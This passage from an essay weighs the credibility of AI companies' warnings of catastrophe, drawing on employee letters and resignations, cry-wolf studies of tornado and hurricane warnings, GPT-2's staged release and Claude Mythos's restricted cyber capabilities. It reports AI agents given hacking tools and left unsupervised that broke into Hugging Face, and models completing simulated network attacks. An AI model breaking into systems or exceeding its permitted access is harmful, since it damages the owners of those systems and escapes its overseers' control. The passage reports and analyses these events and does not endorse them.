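A warning would be reassuring only if the firm warned more often when there was no danger, as in the last row. This might happen if the firm talked freely about dangers it considered imaginary and kept quiet about real ones. Tobacco companies did play down a real danger, but that is only half of the pattern. Anyone who feels safer after hearing an AI company's warning is also assuming that the company talks freely about dangers it considers imaginary, and should have some evidence for that.

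Distrust can also lower her estimate by making her think a powerful enough system is less likely to be built. If her 10% came from a 50% chance that somebody builds one and a 20% chance that it then does the harm, halving the first figure lowers her estimate to 5%. Distrust of advertisements for coding assistants could have the same effect, so it isn't specific to warnings.

How much she should lower her estimate depends on how much of her belief came from the companies. If outside evidence alone would have brought her to 40%, discarding every company claim lowers her belief from 50% to 40%, and the risk from 10% to 8%. Some of the evidence comes from outside the companies. Nolan (2026) writes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face detected and contained the July break-in by itself, and reported it to law enforcement, days before OpenAI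 connected the break-in with OpenAI's own tests.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is therefore stronger about motives than about capability. They describe what would happen if somebody built a superintelligence. People who hear the warning also need to know how likely that is and how soon it might happen, and the companies hold much of the best evidence on those questions.

### What a warning costs the person who gives it

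A speaker who would stay silent unless worried is more like the firm in the table's first row than the one in its second. Costly signals are one way to identify such speakers. An AI company's general talk of extinction isn't a very costly signal, judging by what analysts said in September 2026. *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026) reports that Naveen Sarma of S&P answered "No" when asked whether investors care about an AI apocalypse. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the danger might even help the companies, since governments and businesses would have to buy AI to defend themselves. The investor Paul Kedrosky reported a fear that the talk could backfire by prompting the White House to take a stake in the company and dilute everyone else's. But Anthropic warned of catastrophe in its prospectus and still priced its shares at $83 in November, above the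 expected range of $70 to $78, according to *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down* (Ingram, 2026).

Individual employees can lose more than a company does. Three events in the summer of 2026 cost the people involved very different amounts.

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signers that day, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signers feared that AI would soon automate AI research and that progress might then run "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development.

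Most of them risked little by signing. They didn't ask any company to slow down yet, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so about three-quarters of the signers were publicly agreeing with their employers. A copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows that 267 people signed anonymously. Those people didn't risk their reputations, although their caution suggests that some of them thought a signature could harm them.

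The numbers are also less impressive as a share of staff. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thezvi quotes a count that put the signers at 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Senior researchers signed at a much higher rate. Many of those who didn't sign may never have seen the letter, so the count doesn't show how many disagreed.

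The letter's mild wording fits badly with the idea that the people behind it were exaggerating for effect. If they had wanted to advertise AI by frightening the public, they could have chosen much more frightening words. The letter opens with the hope of a "dramatically better future" and never mentions extinction. Soares complained that it was "softpedaling", and that nobody would write so cheerfully about a bridge that engineers thought might collapse. The blogger thezvi defended the vagueness as necessary to get so many signatures.

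Robert O'Callahan, a software engineer at Google, signed the letter and responded to the sceptics. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) says that everyone he knows who signed it is sincere. He suspects that people who look for hidden motives are partly afraid, because it would be disturbing if the signers meant what they said. He knows these signers and most critics don't, so his word about them carries some weight. His guess about the critics is less useful because it dismisses their view by attributing a motive to them, which is what he objects to when they do it to him.

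Jacob Coxon, one of the signers, resigned from Anthropic six weeks later and wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before 2030. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been there for four months and that employees had to stay for six before they received any shares. By leaving, he gave up his salary and his stake in a company that was about to go public. He also said he was leaving the industry, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Most other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and presumably kept their shares, and some stayed in the industry. Jan Leike, for example, left OpenAI in 2024 with a complaint about its safety culture and now works for Anthropic.

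Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he could still profit if talk of doom raises the value of every AI company. But he also suggested that the world might need a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities, which would be an odd proposal from someone trying to raise OpenAI's value. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that his post had 169 million views within five days, and that the Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before the post appeared. The timing shows planning, as one would expect from anyone who resigns in order to be heard. His testimony about Anthropic was limited. In Mills's interview, he said he had not seen the company compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners in future.

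Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI do what its developers intend, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Hubinger kept his job, and Amodei told CNN a few days later that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, so Hubinger doesn't seem to have risked much by saying Coxon was right.

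Hubinger's reply still has some value as evidence because he also admitted that Anthropic did not have a plan for keeping a superintelligence under control and was not clearly on track to find one. A company that wants to look powerful may benefit from saying that its technology is dangerous, but it gains much less from saying that it doesn't know how to make the technology safe. In its official statement that week, Anthropic said it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, which is what one would expect a company to say about its own product.

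Amodei gave up less than either of them. In an essay published on 12 September, the day before he spoke to CNN, he wrote that slowing AI development "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". According to paddo, Amodei's agreement with Coxon "cost nothing and changed nothing". Because he agreed about the danger but rejected the most expensive remedy, his agreement is weak evidence of what he believes.

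### How much sincerity proves

Even if Coxon's resignation proves that he believes what he says, it is evidence of danger only to the extent that the beliefs of people like him depend on whether the danger is real. Suppose a researcher in his position would come to fear extinction 60% of the time if the danger were real, and 40% of the time if it weren't, because he works among people who talk about it every day. Someone who had put the chance of danger at 10% should then raise it to about 14%. The resignation can't justify a larger increase, because it only removes doubt about what he thinks.

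More people like him add less evidence than they seem to. Ten such believers are not independent witnesses, because they have read the same essays, seen the same test results and socialized with one another. If she repeated the calculation for each as though they were independent, she would wrongly end up above 85%. The 533 Anthropic employees on the July list are likewise much closer to a few independent witnesses than to 533. Signers from rival companies add more, since they work with different models and have less reason to help one another.

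Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares the reach of Coxon's post with that of a similar 2024 post by Leike, which drew 6.1 million views. He attributes part of the difference to public anger about data centres, and part to what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which repetition makes a claim seem more plausible. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the number of views does not show whether Coxon's claim is true.

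Insiders see AI models before the public does, an advantage that these sums leave out. For that reason, Axios thought it reckless to ignore them, while conceding that their warnings were vague and impossible to check. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said that more senior employees tended to be more worried. If he is right, concern rises with access to information, as it should if the information is alarming. It also rises with the size of people's shareholdings, and perhaps with the years they have spent among others who share the fear. Hubinger has not shown how he arrived at 10%, so outsiders can't tell how much of it comes from test results they haven't seen.

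Cal Newport accepts that the warnings are sincere but thinks they are wrong. He argues in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that commercial interest doesn't explain the companies' behaviour, since they could stop work on their riskiest agents with almost no effect on their projected revenue. He attributes it instead to a Silicon Valley ideology in which superintelligence will either save the world or destroy it. He describes the systems behind the summer's break-ins as fairly simple programs that repeatedly prompt a language model for the next step and then carry it out. He says they were dangerous because their developers gave them hacking tools, removed their safeguards and left them running for days without supervision. He doesn't believe such programs can become superintelligent on their own, because the abilities of language models are too uneven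 and limited.

The evidence about sincerity doesn't answer Newport, because he doubts AI's capability. The forecasting record Todd compiled is more relevant. It suggests that people who assumed AI would soon reach its limits have usually been wrong lately, though that doesn't prove progress will continue to superintelligence. Newport doesn't find his own conclusion very comforting, since he expects unpredictable software with access to powerful tools to do a great deal of damage anyway. He thinks talk of extinction is deranged, but he still wants the companies to stop racing to build the kind of agents whose break-ins alarmed Coxon.

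## Whether repeated alarms use up credibility

A sincere warning can still do harm if nothing happens and the people who heard it ignore the next one. Jones thinks this is already happening with AI. He considers AI that builds bioweapons or attacks critical infrastructure a serious risk, though he can sound as if he denies that AI is dangerous, and he complains that constant hyperbole has diluted such risks. When somebody announces a new catastrophe, he no longer knows whether it is one or "whether an IPO lurks around the corner", and he thinks the public is increasingly unsure too. He argues that false alarms make AI's real harms worse, because citizens who don't know what to believe can't demand the right rules. However, he also mentions that 89% of the public supports regulation, which would be surprising if people had stopped listening to warnings.

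The AI critic Gary Marcus also objects to talk of extinction, but he gives warnings of his own. In October 2026 he predicted that AI would cost lives and said that self-regulation was not enough (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*). A month earlier, Coxon had told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that humans might not be here in five years. Marcus replied that Cooper needn't worry about that (Marcus, 2026, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*). He defended Coxon against personal attacks and found him credible on what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe. But he said he had never seen a sophisticated explanation of how a superintelligent machine would kill every human, and he blamed a decade of such talk for making the frontier developers richer and more powerful.

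Jones fears that people will stop heeding alarms, while Marcus objects that alarms encourage venture capitalists, who "toss in billions more" whenever somebody predicts the end of humanity. Both could be right, since investors could keep spending even as the public lost patience. At a New York Times conference in late 2024, the journalist Kevin Roose came closer to Jones's worry when he said that people were starting to discount safety advocates' predictions "because systems keep being released and keep not ending the world".

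### Whether anyone has cried wolf yet

Jones gives no example of a warning of AI catastrophe whose predicted date has passed. Around the start of 2025, a safety advocate asked on Twitter for any specific prediction of catastrophe that events had already disproved. None of the replies contained one. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and many were sympathetic to the advocate's side, so the search was far from thorough. But the critics whose accusations prompted the request hadn't cited any failed predictions either.

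The search found some proposals that look excessive in hindsight. In 2023 the Future Society, a nonprofit, proposed outside audits and strict security for models trained with as few as 10²³ operations, although companies had already released models trained with more. They have since built much larger ones without a catastrophe. Proposing to audit a model isn't the same as predicting that it will cause a catastrophe, but a legislator who hears a dozen such proposals may not remember the difference. People also cite OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2, an early language model, but the company was worried about misuse such as disinformation.

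Many of the best-known warnings can't be proved wrong yet. Hinton said in 2023 that AI smarter than humans would arrive in five to 20 years, so nobody can call that wrong before 2043. Yudkowsky has repeatedly refused to give a date. Distant or missing deadlines protect a speaker from embarrassment, but they are also a reason to give him less credit, since he has risked less. The advocate who ran the search accepted that it would be fair to say the safety movement had cried wolf if AI capable of disempowering humanity had not appeared within ten years at most.

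Some of the warnings made in 2026 include dates for the events they describe. Amodei's warning about a swarm of AI agents has the earliest, between March and September 2027. But Amodei, Coxon and Hubinger all spoke only of what could happen.

If people act on a warning, it can be hard to tell afterwards whether it was a false alarm. Before 2000, programmers spent more than a decade repairing software that stored years as two digits and might have failed when 1999 became 2000. Very little broke on 1 January, and many people decided the scare had been foolish, though the repairs may be why so little broke. People knew how to fix that bug, and governments were confident before the date arrived that the work had succeeded. There is no agreed fix for AI that pursues the wrong goals, so if 2027 passes quietly, it will be harder to tell whether the warnings were wrong.

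### What a quiet year proves

In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a doctor whose patient wants to take an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg may be unsafe, then 250 mg, then 500 mg. The patient takes each dose, feels fine and concludes that the doctor is a fraud. Then he takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor was right to warn every time, because any drug is toxic at some dose and neither of them knew which.

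Alexander thinks critics of AI safety make the patient's mistake. Opponents of a California safety bill complained that advocates had worried about smaller models, which turned out to be harmless, and were now worrying about bigger ones. But a harmless model shows only that models of that size are harmless. He contrasts the AI warnings with those of a pundit who says before each election that the Republicans will abolish democracy if they win. That risk doesn't grow by itself from one election to the next, so each Republican term that democracy survives should make her warning less credible.

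When an event a pundit warned about doesn't happen, how much that should count against her depends on the probability she gave. Suppose a listener starts out thinking that she and a friend who says the risk is practically zero are equally likely to be right. If she put the chance at 2% per term, three terms without the event should lower his confidence in her only from 50% to 48.5%. If she had said 90%, it should fall to about 0.1%.

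The same calculation works for AI. Hubinger puts the risk at just over 10% for the next decade, so a decade without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence against that estimate. Someone who now gives equal credence to Hubinger and to a sceptic who puts the risk at zero should still give Hubinger about 47% in 2036 if no catastrophe has occurred. For a speaker who had said 90%, credence would fall from 50% to 9%.

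Even warnings that give a low probability can lose credibility if enough of them pass without harm. Kat Woods's *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* points out that one quiet night doesn't discredit a boy who said there was a 5% chance of a wolf. Sixty quiet nights in a row would count against him, because if the chance really were 5% each night and the nights were independent, a run that long would happen less than one time in 20.

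Alexander's comparison with the drug suits some harms better than others. He says it would be surprising if AI never became able to hack important systems, which has been hard to dispute since the summer of 2026. But while every drug has a fatal dose, nobody knows whether AI can become capable enough to kill everyone. Marcus expects machines to become superintelligent eventually but doubts that they would do so. If he is right, the risk of extinction needn't rise with each new model, and an uneventful release is at least slight evidence that people who expected worse were wrong.

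### The price of a false alarm

A warning can be worth giving even if it will probably turn out to be false. Suppose a wolf attack would do a village 100 times as much harm as a wasted trip up the hill. The villagers then break even if they answer 99 false alarms for each one that saves the flock, so the shepherd should call them whenever the chance of a wolf is above 1%. One writer on AI risk has used this calculation to argue that people should be less ashamed of having raised a false alarm.

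The calculation ignores lost credibility, because it assumes that villagers respond as readily to the hundredth alarm as to the first. Suppose instead, using invented figures, that 80% come at first and each false alarm cuts turnout by 5% from its previous level. After ten false alarms 48% come, and after 99 only about one villager in 200 does. The table, also based on invented figures, shows how many false alarms the village can then tolerate if wasted effort and sheep saved are both proportional to turnout.

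| Cut in response after each false alarm | Villagers who come after ten false alarms | False alarms worth raising before a real one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99 |
| 1% | 72% | 68 |
| 5% | 48% | 34 |
| 10% | 28% | 22 |

Even in the last row, the village should put up with 22 false alarms. A cry-wolf effect would justify raising fewer alarms, but not waiting until it is certain there is a wolf.

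The villagers may also have less at stake than the shepherd. If a wolf would be only ten times as bad for them as the trip, they should stop coming when more than nine in ten alarms are false, while the shepherd still has good reason to shout. People who fear extinction have a similar problem with a government that worries mainly about losing its AI industry to another country, because the two can agree on how likely an alarm is to be true and still disagree about whether to respond.

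### False alarms in the laboratory

The size of the cut looks important in the table, and psychologists have studied it for decades. In *Cry Wolf* (1984), Breznitz described laboratory experiments on the "false alarm effect". He varied the pacing of the warnings, the probability of the threat and people's opportunities to protect themselves, and he tried to restore lost credibility by explaining why an alarm had been false. In *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, LeClerc (2014) reviews later research on warning systems for drivers that gives some support to this last idea, because it linked knowing the cause of a false alarm with more tolerance for it.

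LeClerc recruited 388 students at the University of Washington to play the manager of a road maintenance company. On each of 60 nights, they saw a temperature forecast and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000, and not salting cost $5,000 if the roads froze, so it paid to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. Most of the students also got advice from a computer program, and the chance of freezing at which it recommended salting differed between groups.

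| Chance of freezing at which the program advised salt | Nights it advised salt | False alarms | Freezing nights it missed (of 18) | Total cost of following the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | $56,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | $70,000 |

When the program's advice was cheapest to follow, almost two-thirds of its warnings were false alarms. The program could avoid most false alarms only by missing most of the freezing nights. Following the most alarmist version cost just $1,000 more than following the best one.

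LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* that students made worse decisions at both the highest and the lowest false alarm rates. Slightly lowering the false alarm rate did not significantly change how often the students followed the advice. They followed it more often and made better decisions when the forecast also gave the probability of freezing. The experiment only tested false alarm rates from 53% to 68%, so it can't show how people treat a source that is nearly always right.

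Two of LeClerc's other results are less encouraging for people who issue warnings. In an earlier version of the game, nearly 60% of the recommendations were false alarms, and participants stopped following the advice after only three nights on average. In another version, the forecasts were poor in the first half and better in the second, but participants did not regain the trust they had lost.

Advice that doesn't state its uncertainty seems especially likely to lose credibility after false alarms. In a different experiment, people who received only a recommendation to act were more vulnerable to this cry-wolf effect than people who received probabilities. A forecast that included both had most of the benefits of each.

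### Tornadoes and hurricanes

Students who lose play money may care less than people who could lose their homes. Tornado warnings in the United States are a better test, since about three in four are false alarms and the rate varies from place to place. Simmons and Sutter found that tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms, even after accounting for factors such as the tornado's strength and the length of the warning. They estimated 12% to 29% more deaths where the false alarm rate was one standard deviation higher (a typical amount of variation between areas).

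Casualties are an indirect measure because they don't show who took shelter. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people within a month of each storm what they had done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have acted on the warning. The researchers estimated that a false alarm rate ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of acting.

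But the same people had little idea how common false alarms were. Almost 65% rated the frequency at one or two on a ten-point scale, where one meant "never", and these ratings didn't predict who had acted. If false alarms were reducing people's trust, they would probably have noticed more of them. Some other difference between the counties may explain part of the result, and Trainor and colleagues urged caution about it.

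Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such pattern. They surveyed 4,162 residents of 12 southeastern states and compared the answers with county records. Neither the actual false alarm rate nor the number of warnings predicted whether people had taken protective action. Residents guessed that 39% of warnings were false, but the actual rate in their counties averaged about 87%. Those who guessed higher were slightly more likely to have acted, the opposite of what an earlier survey had found. After a false alarm, residents felt relief and gratitude, and no more anger than during the warning. About 58% agreed that false alarms made them more likely to listen next time, though people can easily overestimate how well they will behave.

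These surveys suggest that a loss of 5% per false alarm is too high for tornadoes. The counties had issued about 12 or 13 warnings each over five years, about 11 of them false. At 5% per false alarm, the response would have fallen from 80% to about 46%, and much further in counties with more warnings. Lim and colleagues would probably have noticed declines that large.

Studies of what people believe about the warnings suggest the opposite. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) reports a large regional survey in which people who thought the warnings inaccurate had less trust in the National Weather Service, and people with less trust were less likely to say they would take shelter in future. The survey asked about a hypothetical warning, so the answers may not match what people do under a real one.

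False alarms about hurricanes should test people's patience more, since evacuating is much more trouble than spending a few minutes in a cellar. In 1996 the South Carolina coast went through two evacuations, for Hurricanes Bertha and Fran, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina. Dow and Susan Cutter found in *Crying Wolf* (1998) that the first false alarm had little effect on people's decisions about the second storm. Residents cared more about whether official orders took account of their own situation. LeClerc, however, cites research in which people gave earlier false alarms as a reason for staying put.

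The results conflict partly because researchers measure different things, such as deaths, reports of past behaviour, stated intentions and play money, which needn't all change together. Reviewers can also interpret the same study differently. Lim and colleagues count the salting experiment as evidence against a cry-wolf effect because a small cut in false alarms didn't help, although participants made worse decisions when the false alarm rate was highest. On balance, false alarms probably do reduce trust somewhat, but at least for storms the loss is small enough that people tolerate a great many of them.

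### Experts who would rather say nothing

Experts seem to expect harsher treatment. Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024), in *Crying wolf*, ran ten studies with 5,342 participants and found that people are reluctant to warn about unlikely disasters because they expect blame if nothing happens. In one study, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance of a deadly new virus within three years. A $10 billion vaccine programme would prevent all the harm, but the money would be wasted if the virus never appeared. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their willingness to warn society at 4.56 if they would be publicly identified and 5.25 if they could stay anonymous.

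That is a moderate difference, and most participants were only imagining that their reputations were at stake. But AI researchers showed a similar fear when Caviola's team asked 500 of them about two AI risks that were equally important to prepare for. The researchers worried more about being criticized for warning of the unlikely, severe risk than for warning of the likelier, milder one. The fear has some basis, since judges and lawyers in another study thought a warning less justified if the harm did not occur.

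If experts do hold back for this reason, the warnings that reach the public don't represent expert opinion as a whole. A researcher who puts the chance of disaster at 2% keeps quiet, while one who puts it at 50% speaks publicly. The public then hears mostly from people whose predictions will look worst if nothing happens, and may conclude that the whole field exaggerates. Trying to reduce false alarms by shaming everyone who raises them could therefore make the remaining ones more confident.

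Participants were much more willing to speak up if others had already done so. This may be one reason AI researchers often warn in letters with hundreds of signatures, though sharing the blame also means each signer risks less, which makes a signature weaker evidence of conviction.

An easier remedy may be to say at the start how likely the harm is. Speakers who had initially called the risk unlikely but worth addressing kept more of their credibility when the harm didn't occur. In the salting experiment, too, giving a probability made people more willing to follow advice. Some campaigners reply that politicians seldom act urgently on hedged language, a claim the studies don't test.

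### How far this carries over to AI

A tornado warning covers a stated area and period, so people can check afterwards whether it was right. The 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI gave no date, so it can't be checked in this way. Nobody would survive to confirm a correct extinction warning, so people can only ever see such warnings fail or remain unresolved, however good the forecasters are. The same forecasters' predictions about smaller matters, such as what AI will be able to do next year, are a better guide to how much to trust them.

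People may also lose their fear of AI without hearing any false alarms. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) distinguishes learning about a risk from descriptions, such as warnings, from learning about it through experience, and treats both as imperfect ways to learn. Rare dangers tend to seem less likely to people who learn from experience. Someone who uses a chatbot every day and comes to no harm is learning from experience that AI is safe. In a poll, this loss of fear would look just like a cry-wolf effect, but safety advocates couldn't have prevented it by keeping quiet.

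One agency issues all tornado warnings in the United States, whereas warnings about AI come from executives, academics, employees and campaigners, who often disagree. Jones holds the whole industry's failed promises against Coxon. It would be fairer to judge each speaker separately, and to penalise false reassurance too. Ripberger and colleagues counted both missed tornadoes and false alarms as errors. By that standard, Marcus also lost some credibility when he dismissed a correct forecast about AI and mathematics.

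So far, the public still appears to be paying attention. After more than three years of prominent warnings, Coxon's resignation post drew far more views than Leike's did in 2024. Some viewers came to mock the post, and others may have read it without believing it, but if people were tiring of the warnings, each new one would normally get less attention.

The weather research is least helpful on the question of motive. The National Weather Service has nothing to sell, so people can treat a false alarm as an honest mistake. The boy who cried wolf was lying, and many people suspect AI companies of something similar. None of the tornado studies tested what happens when the forecaster profits from fear of storms. Independent academics who warn about AI are in roughly the weather service's position, so they can probably raise a number of false alarms without losing much credibility, and probably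 more than a company preparing to sell shares can.

People who doubt an alarm may look for confirmation instead of ignoring it. In Carnation, Washington, a siren meant to warn residents if the dam above the town fails has repeatedly gone off by mistake. In Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, resident Collienne Becker said that if she heard it again, she would probably panic, then wait and try to work out whether it was real. In the surveys by Lim and colleagues, 55% of people said that after a false alarm they would seek more information before acting on the next one. In one set of laboratory experiments, most participants left many alarms unanswered when half or fewer were genuine, but far fewer went unanswered when people could check whether they were real. People can check a tornado warning by turning on the television or looking at the sky, but they can usually check an AI company's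 warning only with the company itself, which makes it more tempting to ignore.

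## When the evidence for a warning comes from the company itself

Outsiders sometimes soon have their own evidence about what an AI company says. In 2019 other researchers needed about six months to rebuild a language model that OpenAI had withheld over fears of misuse. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, described a break-in by OpenAI's models before OpenAI did. That autumn cryptographers judged one of Anthropic's results within days. Anthropic's claims for Claude Mythos in April 2026 were harder to test, because Anthropic decided who could use the model. These cases give some idea of whether sceptics change their minds once someone outside the company has the evidence.

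### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, on 14 February 2019. The company worried that people would use it to mass-produce misleading news, abuse, spam and fake posts, so it said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold the full model, the training data and the training code. It published a version 8% of the full size, according to MIT Technology Review.

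At that point an outsider could try the small model, read a technical paper and look at samples OpenAI had picked by hand. OpenAI was fairly open about the model's weaknesses, reporting that about half of its attempts failed even on popular subjects and that it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. The company also said it wasn't sure its decision was right and that some other researchers could reproduce the model anyway, but it wanted to give the field more time to discuss the dangers first.

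OpenAI's decision not to release its full language model was controversial. Some people pointed out that Photoshop already let anyone make fake media. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI on the grounds that fakes had never been so easy to produce and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, publishing successively larger versions of GPT-2 and sharing the biggest with selected partners. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that the partners confirmed the model's text could be as credible as New York Times articles and was very hard to detect. By August OpenAI knew of five other groups that had rebuilt the complete model, and it had found no malicious use of the versions already in circulation. It released the full model that November.

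OpenAI said GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, released it nine months later, and nothing much happened. The story probably became the standard example of AI hype because it is so easy to retell. When Anthropic restricted Mythos seven years later, a reader commenting on Schneier's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* called the supposed danger "pure marketing hype" and compared it to OpenAI's claim about GPT-2.

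The story is right about GPT-2 itself. Once the full model was public, OpenAI's caution could no longer explain the lack of harm, so the model can't have been very dangerous. But the partners had confirmed the claim about its capabilities. Only the fear of harm proved excessive, and OpenAI had expressed it tentatively. Its broader prediction, that language models would make fake text cheap to produce, has come true with later models.

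Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, co-wrote the 2019 announcement. A suspicious reader could conclude that he learned then how much attention a company gets by withholding a model, but the record fits equally well with his having worried about misuse all along.

### Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public, because it was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. About 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple, got access so they could repair their own systems first. Anthropic gave them $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.

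Anthropic's researchers published the evidence the same day in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They reported that the model had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos produced 181 working attacks, while Anthropic's previous best model had produced two in several hundred attempts.

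Outsiders could check very little of this. More than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so describing them publicly would have helped criminals. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify", and as a partial substitute they published hashes, which are short strings of characters that a computer calculates from a document. After a flaw is fixed, Anthropic releases the document, and anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that Anthropic had the same text in April. This doesn't show how many worthless reports Anthropic also had.

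Anthropic had also paid security contractors to review 198 of the model's reports. In 89% of cases, they gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model had. Carlini and colleagues calculated that if the pattern held, Mythos had found more than a thousand further critical flaws. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that claims about thousands of flaws rested on just 198 reviews, and called the launch "part-marketing, part-truth".

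Anthropic normally sent the most severe flaws to human reviewers first, so the 198 reviewed reports were probably not a random sample, and readers may be able to infer little from them about the rest. If the sample were random, 198 reviews would be enough to estimate the rate of agreement to within about five percentage points.

Fortune (2026) reported that the announcement caused panic in the industry, though David Lindner, who has worked in security for 25 years, was sceptical. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, and his co-author David Lie complained that Anthropic had shown the public only a "highlight reel". Nobody outside the company knew how often Mythos reported flaws that weren't there. Researchers had found that similar models that catch nearly every real flaw also report plausible-sounding flaws in code that programmers have already fixed.

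Carlini and colleagues partly addressed this problem by concentrating on errors in how programs handle memory, which standard testing tools can confirm automatically. When an earlier Claude model reported 112 such errors in Firefox, every one was real. But this approach doesn't help with other kinds of flaw.

In AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says that the restricted release of Mythos supports Anthropic's "safety first" image while making it harder for experts to validate the company's claims. She also notes that Anthropic did not compare Mythos with existing security tools. Another expert in the same article found the claims substantial and did not regard the launch as theatre. Khlaaf is right that the restriction made the claims harder to check, because it kept out critics as well as criminals. That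 effect does not establish Anthropic's motive, however, and Schneier and Lie took the decision to hold the model back as "evidence of seriousness" even as they called for independent audits.

Sam Altman called Anthropic's launch of Claude Mythos "fear-based marketing" and compared it to telling people that you have built a bomb, are about to drop it on them and will sell them a shelter for $100 million, according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). The comparison was a little unfair because Anthropic was giving away $100 million in credits, though free credits are also a good way to win customers.

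Fast Company Middle East's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping* says that OpenAI released its own security tool not long afterwards and restricted access to that too. In fact, OpenAI had begun restricting access earlier. Schneier and Lie's essay, which Schneier posted on 17 April, five days before Shopifreaks covered Altman's remark on 22 April, already mentions that OpenAI was withholding a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber from the general public.

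Altman had as much reason to belittle a rival's product as Anthropic had to praise it. OpenAI's handling of its own model is better evidence of what the company believed than his comments about Anthropic's model. Both companies could be using the same marketing trick, but each also gave up business from the customers it turned away.

### What outside testers found

The UK government's AI Security Institute published test results within weeks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* says that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The model was also the first to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. It finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

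Mythos could not finish a second simulation. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether Mythos would get into a well-defended system. In May the institute tested a newer version, which finished the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The institute had estimated in February that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat that pace, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, but it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

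By June, outsiders had enough evidence to weigh the claims as a whole. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a security flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the existing trend (likely range three to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had said that the two models were equally good. Epoch AI found that some of their comparisons used an early version of Mythos, and others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

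Whether Mythos was unusually good at finding flaws was less clear. Serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations exceeded their 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But spending on the search also rose sharply, and the organisations might have found as many by spending the same money on older models. The security company Aisle said that even some small public models could recognise several of the flaws described in Anthropic's announcement.

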